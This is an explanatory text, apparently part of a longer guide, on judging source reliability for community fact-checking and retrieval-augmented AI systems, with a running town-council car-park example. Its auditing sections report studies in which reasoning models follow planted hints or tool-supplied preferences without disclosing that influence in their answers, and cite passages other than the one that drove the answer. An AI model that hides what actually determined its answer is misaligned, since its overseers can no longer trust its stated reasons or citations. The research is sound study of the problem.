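Support from both sides often coincides with truth but does not prove it. *Community Notes* (2025) cites research suggesting that, in some domains at least, notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate. In an experiment on Twitter (now X), Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw the selected notes were less likely to reshare the annotated posts. Outsiders can also check the system because X publishes its code and data. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and reproduced the status of 99.7 percent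 of notes.

One weakness is delay, because a note has to wait for ratings from both sides. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which posts received about 50 percent fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10 percent fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, criticism of the delay led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

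Coverage is another weakness, since most notes never reach the public. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the published share had broadly declined since May 2024. The gaps are systematic, because an accurate note about a divisive post may get support from only one side and stay hidden, like note A. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* and concluded that this is a consequence of the design.

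Rewarding raters for agreement can weaken the system further. In September 2022, the platform began scoring raters on whether their ratings matched each note's final status, and required a good score to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes. Elon Musk bought the company that October, so the scoring rule may not be the only cause. But raters who expect a penalty for dissent have a reason to guess the outcome instead of giving their own view, which makes agreement between the two sides less informative.

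Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method subtracts the model's predicted rating from each rater's actual rating and gives more weight to raters whose differences vary little. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority can therefore keep full influence. The method predicted new ratings better than X's method, but they did not test whether it selected more accurate notes.

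### Who should choose the standard

The main argument for institutional authority is that most people can't check most claims themselves. Marchal and colleagues point out that nobody has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. Institutions can also publish their methods and correct their mistakes. When Loru and colleagues asked 50 volunteers to judge Italian news sites from each site's homepage and up to two articles, the volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's ratings. This supports relying on professional raters if NewsGuard is right about those sites, which the experiment did not test.

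The argument for letting users choose is strongest when the disagreement is about values. Two residents can accept the same facts about the car park and still disagree about whether the council's lawyer or a tenants' group is the better judge of whether the sale was fair. Users may also have good reasons to distrust an institution, such as its having a stake in the answer. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, states that the company should not be "the arbiters of truth" and that it relies on users instead of outside fact-checkers. However, such a system lets the people who rate notes decide, rather than each reader.

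Both approaches can entrench mistakes. If an authority misjudges an outlet, the mistaken rating can enter the training text of many models, and their agreement may look like independent support for it. If users choose their own sources, they may choose ones that agree with them. Yang and Menczer warn that models tailored to users' views could worsen echo chambers, and their tests with Republican and Democratic roles suggest that a model would readily follow users' choices.

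A reasonable compromise is to let users choose whose judgment to hear on questions of value, but score factual claims against original records that neither the users nor the authority selected. The builder should also test sources on questions where the authority later changed its position, because a score based on agreement with the authority penalizes a source that was right before the authority was.

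### Writing a source policy

A builder should put these choices in writing before estimating any reliability. OpenAI and Anthropic publish general rules for their models' behaviour, in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A builder should read the current version for the model in use, because that model's training may determine what it does wherever the builder's own policy is silent. For an assistant that answers questions about the town council, a policy might look like this:

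| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Votes, budgets and contracts, with a separate reliability for each |
| Period | Claims from the past two years, with new estimates every three months |
| Standard | For votes and prices, the signed minutes and contracts. For legality, a court ruling if there is one, and otherwise the auditor's opinion, with the auditor named. For whether a decision was wise, a statement that both sides accept, or else both views |
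| Exceptions | An original document overrides the auditor if it contradicts the facts behind the auditor's opinion. The council's own statements don't settle whether it broke its rules |
| Who may change it | Two named editors together, with a public record of the date and reason. Users may add sources for questions of value but can't change reliability scores |

The exceptions matter most in the car park case, where they would lead the assistant to report the single vote and add that the auditor approved the sale without reading the minutes. Without them, it would rely on the auditor and report that the sale was legal, even though it had the minutes.

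The last row also has to exclude the sources themselves. If S3 publishes a page stating that AI systems should treat it as the council's official record, that is one more claim by S3 and should not affect the policy.

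## Giving reliability estimates to a model that answers from documents

Once a builder has chosen a standard and estimated each source's reliability, the estimates still have to affect the answers. In a retrieval-augmented system, they can enter at five points:

| Where the estimate enters | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources or documents | Keeps false pages away from the model at little cost | A correct page from a low-rated source disappears without anyone noticing |
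| Ranking documents | A very relevant page can make up for a low rating | A reliable page about something else can displace a relevant one |
| Telling the model | The model can consider the source together with the text | The model may ignore the estimate or follow it too far |
| Voting outside the model | People can inspect and recompute every weight | It needs short, comparable answers and a separate model call for each source |
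| Training the model | The prompt needs no extra instructions | The model may learn a shortcut, and fixing it means training again |

A builder can apply a reliability estimate at several of these points, but the estimate then counts more than once. For example, if a site's poor record lowers its ranking and also reduces the weight of its vote, the site is penalized twice for the same record.

### Voting outside the model

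Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, keep each source's documents separate instead of pooling them, so that the model answers once per source. Their system, RA-RAG, can then estimate reliability from agreement, without labelled questions:

1. Write test questions that the sources' documents can answer.
2. For each question and source, fetch the source's most relevant documents and have the model answer from them alone or say "I don't know".
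3. Change any answer that the documents don't support to "I don't know", and group answers that mean the same thing. Two small language programs do this.
4. Run the usual loop for estimating reliability from agreement, with equal starting weights. Here a source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, ignoring every "I don't know", and its next weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources.

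Step 3 matters because a model may answer from memory, and the source would then get credit for the answer. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant documents with trivia questions, it still gave the correct answer 26 percent of the time. The check reduced this to 4 percent.

The weight Nw − 1 is zero for a source that picks at random among N answers. Hwang and colleagues note that N is the largest possible number of different answers, and its value can change which answer wins. In the original five-site example, S1 and S2 agree with the majority on six of the seven questions, and the other three sites agree on five. With N = 5, their weights are 3.29 and 2.57, so "no" wins question 7 by 7.71 to 6.57 and the loop stops with the wrong answer. With N = 2, which is correct for yes/no questions, the weights are 0.71 and 0.43, and "yes" wins by 1.43 to 1.29.

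To answer a user's question, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list, skipping sources that have nothing relevant. It stops when four sources have answered and takes a weighted vote.

The researchers built their test sources from three collections of questions, using 200 questions from each to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the false documents and reworded the true ones. Each source had relevant documents for about 60 percent of the questions. In one version, good sources were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent. These are the accuracies of Llama 3 8B with nine sources on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries:

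| Bad sources | Ordinary RAG | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

With one bad source, majority vote did as well as weighting the sources by reliability, so the entire gain over ordinary RAG came from answering separately for each source. The reliability weights became useful as the number of bad sources increased.

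The test suits the method, however, because the researchers generated every source independently. Each bad source picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so even seven of them rarely agreed, while the two good sources usually did. Seven sites that copied the same false story would lead the loop to the wrong answer, as the three council sites with shared mistakes did.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, and the true figures were 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the news search may have found articles that repeated PolitiFact's verdicts. Claims on specialised subjects would be harder to check this way because fewer sources cover them.

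Consulting only four sources keeps the cost down. With 1,000 sources and GPT-4o-mini, consulting all of them cost 9.6 cents per question and gave 78.0 percent accuracy. Using the four most reliable sources that had something relevant cost less than a tenth of a cent and gave 76.8 percent. Without the relevance check, accuracy was only 68.9 percent. Estimating the reliability of 1,000 sources took almost 15 hours on one graphics processor, and developers have to repeat this as sources change. Until they do, a hacked account keeps the weight it had before the attack.

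### How a prior can shut out a correct page

A cheaper method is to give each type of source a fixed prior, meaning a reliability assumed in advance. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rank documents by

score = similarity to the question × prior

Their priors include 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-written pages.

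Suppose a user asks how much the council got for the car park, and the model reads only three pages. The correct price is £1.2 million. A new site with no track record has published the signed contract. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Page | Price given | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site with the contract | £1.2 million | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Forum post | £2 million | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
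| AI-written page | £2 million | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Regional newspaper, repeating the asking price | £1.5 million | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Council press release from before the sale | £1.5 million | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Trade association report on car parks | None | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Ranking by similarity alone gives the model the first three pages, two of which are wrong. The priors remove both false pages, but also the contract. The model now gets the press release, the newspaper and the trade report, in which £1.5 million appears twice and no other figure conflicts with it. No page from the new site could have been selected, because it would need a similarity of 1.2 to match the trade report and the maximum is 1.

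Adding the two numbers instead of multiplying them is less severe:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × prior

With α = 0.3, the model reads the press release, the contract and the newspaper. But with α = 0.2, it reads the same three pages as with similarity alone, and with α = 0.5, it again leaves out the contract. A builder would have to tune α using labelled questions, including some that only an obscure source answers correctly.

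Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their method on 120 health documents and ten questions. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of misleading documents, which the researchers had planted, fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two questions. Most of the added relevant documents therefore replaced off-topic pages rather than misleading ones. The study didn't measure whether a model's answers improved.

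The researchers call the results exploratory. They set the priors by hand, ran no significance tests, and assigned the planted documents to source types with low priors. An attacker who labelled a false page as peer-reviewed would avoid the penalty.

### Sources with no record

The priors above are lower for an unknown source than for a blog. If the unknown site got 0.64, the average of the seven known types, the contract would score 0.59 and reach second place. A site created yesterday to spread a false price would get the same prior, so a higher prior for unknown sites works best with a limit on how many of them can reach the model at once.

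Another approach is to give every source the same starting score and adjust it using feedback. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise a source's score when its documents contribute to a correct answer and lower it when the answer is wrong. They simulated six sources whose documents ranged from entirely accurate to entirely corrupted. When all six covered the same questions, accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 30.6 to 42.7 percent. When each covered different questions, accuracy rose only from 28.7 to 30.6 percent, because the best source often had no relevant documents. They recorded the scores on a public blockchain so that no operator could secretly change them, which cost 1.1 to 2.6 cents for each source updated.

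This feedback can also keep new sources from being retrieved. In a run with a larger model, the best source's share of the retrieved documents grew from about 40 percent to more than 80 percent, while the other sources' scores hardly moved. A source that the system rarely retrieves gets little feedback, so its score can't recover from a low start. Occasionally retrieving a little-known source would give it a chance to build a record.

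Feedback on one document can also say something about related ones. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, link documents that support or contradict each other or come from the same source. They choose trust scores t between 0 and 1 that minimise a weighted sum of these penalties:

- (t₁ − t₂)² for two documents that support each other or share a source
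- (t₁ + t₂ − 1)² for two that contradict each other
- (t − feedback)² for a document that users have rated

If users have confirmed a page and its score is 0.9, the score of a new page moves towards 0.9 if it supports that page and towards 0.1 if it contradicts it. A document without ratings can therefore get a score, but a correct new document, such as the contract, gets a lower score if it contradicts a well-rated page that is wrong.

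Li and Chen report better retrieval and more correct answers than earlier methods. But two of their three data sets had no source information, so they simulated it by putting true and false documents into separate groups. One rating could then apply to every document in a group, which makes the task easier than rating real websites that publish both true and false information.

### Telling the model about its sources

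Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, compared three of the five entry points on the same data. Their collection, CONFACT, contains 611 fact-checked claims for which a Google search returned both supporting and contradicting pages. They took descriptions of the outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, then used them to filter pages, to adjust the ranking or to inform the model. These are the accuracies when the models answered directly:

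| Use of source credibility | LLaMA-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Filter out low-rated sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Add a credibility score to the ranking | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Describe each source in the prompt | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Describing the sources helped a little, filtering them made almost no difference, and changing their ranking made the results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that the ranking favoured credible pages with little bearing on the claim, and that reducing a description to one number lost information. They also warn that filtering can remove false reports that provide context for the true reports rebutting them.

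The descriptions help less than the paper's text suggests. The paper reports a 10-point improvement in macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims) for LLaMA-3.1, but in the published results, that model's largest gain over the same prompt without descriptions is about 3 points. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, adding descriptions changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.5 points.

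Accuracy is also a poor measure here, since always answering "no" would score 79.5 percent, higher than almost every result in the table. Majority vote scored 79.5 to 79.9 percent, but its macro-F1 was only about 46 percent, so it must have answered "no" to nearly everything.

Adding automatically written descriptions for outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't cover did not clearly improve results further. Descriptions barely helped people either. Four researchers judged claims from the collection with 49 percent accuracy without descriptions and 50 percent with them, though the test had only 20 claims.

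A short reliability label can also affect an answer too much. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped "high" and "low" labels without changing the evidence or source names. The models' confidence and their requests for more evidence moved in a sensible direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed 4 to 23 percent of the confident verdicts of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Many larger models in the binder scenarios had the opposite problem, because they recognised the better record but ignored it.

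Su and colleagues argue that labels should affect only confidence and the decision to search further, and that the content of the evidence should determine the verdict. That rule protects against wrong or manipulated labels, but it is too strict when the content can't settle the conflict. On question 7, swapping the reliabilities of the strong and weak sites should change the answer.

Some of the changes were mistakes under any reasonable rule. If every source becomes less reliable, a model may have reason to abstain, but not to switch from "supported" to "refuted". In one trained 4-billion-parameter model, 74 percent of such reversals happened when the exchange lowered every high label together. A builder can test for this by lowering all the labels at once and counting the reversals.

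Explaining the rule in the prompt increased the number of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 cases. For the same 4-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 8.9 to 20.0 percent. Most of the changes were abstentions, and the prompt also included advice not to commit to a verdict when only low-rated sources were available.

### Training the model

Training on correct verdicts alone doesn't teach a model to use labels well. When Su and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model this way, the share of confident verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5 to 15.0 percent. The model could have learned a shortcut, since every claim with a low-rated source in the training data was false, but that can't be the whole explanation because the extra changes were abstentions, not reversals.

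They then trained the models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. This reduced the smaller model's changes in verdict by 7 to 35 percent in four of six tests without lowering accuracy, but had no detectable effect on the larger model.

A reward can also directly target how a model handles conflicts. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a reward for answers that consider whether sources are independent, attribute conflicting claims and resolve them. Training with this reward alone raised a separate judge's average rating from 2.83 to 4.19. The rating measures how well an answer handles its evidence, not whether it is correct. Models that obeyed the instruction to count each source once sometimes became less accurate.

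Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train a model to abstain when neither its parametric knowledge nor the retrieved documents contain the answer. One added component judges from the question alone whether there is support for an answer, and another also sees the documents. Each divides its belief between "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The conflict between them is

S₁ × U₂ + U₁ × S₂

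where S is the belief in "supported" and U the belief in "unsupported". If the first component has S = 0.8 and U = 0.1 and the second has the reverse, the conflict is 0.65. If the second is mostly uncertain, with S = 0.1 and U = 0.2, the conflict is only 0.17. Training gives more weight to examples with a strong conflict, provided that the component that sees the documents is fairly certain.

With Llama 3.1 8B, ERA scored 0.604 on a combined measure of answering and abstaining, up from the previous best of 0.524. The model abstained on 76 percent of the questions it couldn't answer, but about half of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered. ERA treats the retrieved documents as one body of evidence and doesn't estimate the reliability of S1 or S3 separately, so it can help a model decide when to abstain but can't help it choose between the two sources.

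### When to report the disagreement

Sometimes the best answer is that the sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether an answer admits this. A language model splits the answer into single claims and checks each one against every document. One measure is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The other is the average, over all claims, of

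contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

If an answer says that the council sold the car park, and two sites support this and three contradict it, the second measure is 0.6. If the answer instead says that two sites report a sale and three deny it, the measure is zero because every site supports part of the statement. Lower scores are better. The score depends on how the program splits the sentence, since the program may count "two sites report a sale" as a conflicted claim by itself.

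Liu and colleagues had three models write reports from contradictory documents and found that asking them to acknowledge disagreement had little effect. With GPT-5.4 Mini, a brief instruction to be cautious lowered the share of conflicted claims from 51.3 to 50.4 percent, and detailed rules lowered it to 50.2 percent. With Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9 to 55.8 percent.

Showing a model the specific conflicts in its first answer and asking it to answer again worked better. On TruthfulQA, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9 to 89.0 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for a prompt that only asked it to consider the evidence carefully. Among the questions with detected conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37 of Gemini's 50 wrong answers and made 5 of its 171 correct answers wrong. In one failure, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in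 Singapore, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

That failure suggests that a model also needs information about which pages to trust, but having it assess this itself hardly helped. When gpt-oss-20b assessed the trustworthiness of the documents before its second attempt, accuracy rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 percent, or about one more correct answer in 600. The experiment used the model's own assessments, so it doesn't show whether measured track records for the sources would help more.

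Checking every claim in an answer against every document is slow, since six claims and ten documents require 60 checks. A builder could run these checks only for questions on which the sources disagree.

Whether to choose an answer depends on its probability and on the cost of a mistake. If showing both sides has a fixed cost to the user, such as extra reading time, the system should give a single answer only when its probability is above

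1 − (cost of showing the disagreement / cost of a wrong answer)

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. With the known reliabilities, "yes" on question 7 has a probability of 0.96, so the system can give that answer. But if the reliabilities are estimated from 20 labelled questions, they can easily be wrong by enough that S1 and S2 have a reliability of only 0.7. The probability could then be as low as 0.62, so the system should report the disagreement.

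The system should not give a probability when sources use different definitions or disagree about values. For the car park prices before and after tax, it should report both figures and explain the difference. When it reports a factual disagreement, it should include the evidence, because listing two answers alone makes them look equally likely. For the earlier example, it could write: "The signed contract gives £1.2 million. The council's press release gives £1.5 million, but it predates the sale."

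The system can write this only if both pages reach the model. A builder can make that more likely by reserving one place for the most relevant page that contradicts the leading answer, regardless of its source's rating.

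## Checking a credibility judgment after it is made

A credibility judgment is auditable if another person can see the claims, the source weights and the rule that combines them, recompute the answer, and find out what would have changed it. Someone who disagrees can then point to the claim, weight or step that seems wrong.

An auditable judgment can still be wrong. When the three weaker council sites share three mistakes, the loop that estimates reliability from agreement gives the wrong answer to question 7 a probability of 0.997, and anyone with the table can reproduce that figure. Conversely, a language model may choose the right answer and leave no record of how it did so. Auditing how a system reached its answers is therefore separate from using labelled questions to test how often they are right.

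### Auditing question 7

In the original five-site example, the loop settles on yes for all seven questions. An auditor can set out the result for question 7 like this:

| Site | Its answer | Agreements with the final answers | Reliability | Contribution to yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | yes | 7 of 7 | 8/9 | +2.08 |
| S2 | yes | 7 of 7 | 8/9 | +2.08 |
| S3, S4 and S5, each | no | 4 of 7 | 5/9 | −0.22 |

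The contributions add up to 3.49, so the probability of yes is 0.97 if both answers were equally likely beforehand. With these weights, no would be the more likely answer only if fewer than about 3 percent of such motions passed.

The auditor can then remove a site to see how much the answer depends on it:

| Change | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Remove S1 and keep the other weights | 0.80 |
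| Remove S1 and repeat the estimation | 0.30 |
| Remove S3 and repeat the estimation | 0.98 |

The two results for S1 differ because S1's vote counts toward yes and also helped decide which answer the loop used to score the other sites. S2's reliability of 8/9 includes credit for its yes on question 7, which won only because S1 agreed. If the auditor removes S1's vote but keeps the weights, that credit remains.

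Without S1, the loop starts with a three-to-one vote for "no". S2 then agrees with six of the seven answers and gets a weight of 1.25, while the other three sites agree with five and get 0.69 each. "No" wins by 2.08 to 1.25, and further rounds change nothing. An audit therefore has to repeat the estimation, or it will wrongly report that the answer stays the same without S1.

### What a reliability score means

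An explicit score can still be hard to interpret. Pasternack and Roth (2013) point out in *Latent Credibility Analysis* that a user learns nothing from seeing that an early truth discovery algorithm gave a source a score of 6. TruthFinder's scores look more like probabilities, but with source reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, its basic formula gives 0.99 for yes and 0.94 for no on question 7, and the two answers can't both be that likely.

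Pasternack and Roth instead start by modeling how a source comes to make a claim, so every number is a probability with a stated meaning. They propose four such models, each with an "honesty" parameter H. In the formulas below, D is the probability that a source knows the answer and g is the probability that a guess is right. The last column applies each formula to a yes/no question with H = 0.5, D = 0.9 and g = 0.5.

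| Model | What the source does | Probability that its claim is right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleLCA | States the truth with probability H, otherwise picks a wrong answer | H | 50% |
| GuessLCA | Knows and states the truth with probability H, otherwise guesses | H + (1 − H) × g | 75% |
| MistakeLCA | States the truth if it is honest and knows the answer, otherwise gives a wrong one | H × D | 45% |
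| LieLCA | States the truth if it is honest and knows the answer, lies if it is dishonest and knows it, guesses if it doesn't know | H × D + (1 − D) × g | 50% |

A record that gives a site's honesty as 0.5 is therefore useless unless it also names the model. The word "honesty" can also mislead, because LieLCA may count a Wikipedia editor as a liar for always giving the population of the whole metropolitan area, even though the editor has only used a different definition.

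Clear meanings also help a builder choose a model that suits the sources. For example, some online bookshops consistently shorten authors' names and others copy the prevailing version, which fits LieLCA. One version of LieLCA got 90.8 percent of book authors right, compared with 87.7 percent for the best older algorithm and 85.0 percent for majority vote. On predictions of US Supreme Court decisions, GuessLCA scored 88.7 percent and the best older algorithm 77.4 percent. These are the best results from several versions, and the court data had only 53 decided cases. On city populations the lead was about one percentage point, and Pasternack and Roth could not fully explain why one of their models did better than the others.

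An audit also needs the number of rounds the algorithm ran, because the same claims and formula could give different answers if it stopped at a different point. On the population data, an older algorithm, Investment, was right 86.9 percent of the time after 20 rounds but 75.6 percent once its scores had settled.

Berti-Equille describes the reliability figures from BP-TD, the method that discounts related language models, as a relative ranking and not as calibrated probabilities. A figure of 0.8 therefore does not mean that an agent is right 80 percent of the time. She also released the code, the models' saved answers and the record of their base models, so an auditor can recompute her results, including these figures.

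### Written reasons

A language model that answers question 7 directly has no list of source weights to recompute, but it can give written reasons and citations. These are faithful if they reflect what determined the answer, which is a stricter requirement than being true. If the model draws on its training data for how the council voted and then cites S1, the citation may fully support the answer and still misreport where the answer came from.

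*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for the faithfulness of models' reasoning, and that Anthropic and OpenAI test and report faithfulness differently.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed that answer. In 2,034 cases, the model switched to the professor's answer. Another model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence in 53.9 percent of these cases. A second method, which counted any phrase such as "the professor believes" as acknowledgment, gave 97.3 percent. The models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without giving the professor's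 view as a reason for their answer.

Across all types of hint, a keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An auditor who receives only the answer will miss most of these influences.

Influences from retrieved material may be harder to see. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state that they had tailored it if the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Asking the models to attribute information to its source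 narrowed the gap in seven of them, sometimes only because they less often disclosed tailoring answers to preferences in the user's message. Retrieved documents usually arrive through tools too, but this experiment varied users' preferences, not the names of news sites.

Other evidence is more favourable to written reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, and the observer then predicts its verdict on a patient of a different age. The observers were other language models. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

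(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the 18 models tested, this was between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 said it would not intervene when the same number of people would die either way, but it did intervene when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

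It is more useful for an auditor to ask which change would have reversed the model's answer, because the auditor can then make that change and see whether the answer reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Larger models more often proposed edits that did change their answers, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in model size.

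### Citations

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a few matching words could change which passage a model cites. Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage per sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available.

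The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of statements on three collections of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 percent on a collection of web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan's test measures how often planted words can change which passage the model cites. It doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are wrong, so it supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions. The altered passage did contain the planted words, so the model may have been following its instruction to cite the passages. But a reader who opened the cartoon summary would find the right words and have no reason to suspect that the answer came from elsewhere.

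A model's decision to cite a source may also be separate from its choice of answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other and measured how likely the model was to begin a citation. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the state at the word "Uganda" could restore or remove the citation. The question was the same in both runs, so the difference came from whether the document had also mentioned Uganda. Strengthening the components involved in citation restored over 90 percent of missing citations, with little effect on the accuracy of the answers.

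This evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that matching names can be enough to trigger a citation. For question 7, readers can use a citation to S1 to find a yes, but not to learn how much S1's record counted or why the model rejected three noes.

### Swap tests and internal probes

An auditor can check a model's stated reason by changing the evidence and asking again. If the model says it followed S1 because S1 had a better record, swapping the records of S1 and S3 should change the answer, unless something else settles the question.

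*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of check for unexpected model behaviour. One model misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake once in 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. An investigation typically cost $1 to $2, which is reasonable for an important or disputed answer but expensive for every answer.

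They also tested whether reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, helps predict the results of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 made the predictions, with or without one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model they examined. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely showed that the feature caused the behaviour.

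A probe is a simple program that checks a model's activations for one property. Pradhan and Goley, who found that models may detect a suspicious statistic and still endorse its source, trained probes to tell valid statistics from impossible ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88 in two models given a single claim, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when the models had to combine four sources. A probe that works on isolated claims can therefore give an auditor false confidence about how a model handles conflicts. Even when a probe detects a property, the model may not use it, so the auditor still needs to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

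### What a combined system can still hide

A builder can calculate the vote outside the language model and record every weight, but a model may still find the pages, turn them into claims and write the final answer. If it misreads S3's page, the calculation will reproduce the error, and the auditor will need the original passage to notice it.

If the model receives the reliability figures and makes the choice itself, the recorded figures may not be the ones that mattered. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked four models exam questions, then repeated them with a statement that some source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often models that had first answered correctly switched to that option:

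| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | "Correct 50% of the time" | "Correct 90% of the time" | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

GPT-5.4 may have had good reason to keep an answer it was sure of. But Qwen followed a source that was right 20 percent of the time about as often as one that was right 90 percent of the time. All four models followed an expert with no stated record more often than a source with a record of 90 percent. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so these rates may not apply to systems that let them reason. Still, if a log records that the prompt gave S1 a reliability of 0.9, a reader can't conclude from it that the model used that figure.

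It is safer to calculate the answer outside the model, let the model put it into words, and check that its sentence matches the calculation. This doesn't help with sources missing from the calculation. If the search missed a sixth site that had published the council's minutes, removing S1 to S5 one at a time would not reveal it.

### The audit record and regular tests

For each answer, a builder should keep the following:

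| Record | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Search queries, all results, and the reason for rejecting each unused page | The search or a filter left out an important source |
| A dated copy of each passage, with the claim taken from it | The program misread the page, or the page changed later |
| Known links between sources and any discount for copying | The system counted one report several times |
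| The version of the source policy and of the labelled questions | Someone changed the standard |
| The formula, starting weights, rule for ties, number of rounds and final weights | The answer depends on an unstated setting |
| The model's version, settings, full prompt and complete output | The model changed, or its answer differs from the calculated one |

Saving the complete output lets an auditor judge it later by another standard. Young saved the reasoning and answer from every run, so a second judge could examine all 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The first verdicts alone would not have shown how much the results depended on the judge.

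Some failures appear only when someone tests the system:

| Test | When to run it | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute a random sample of answers | Every week | Missing records or changed code |
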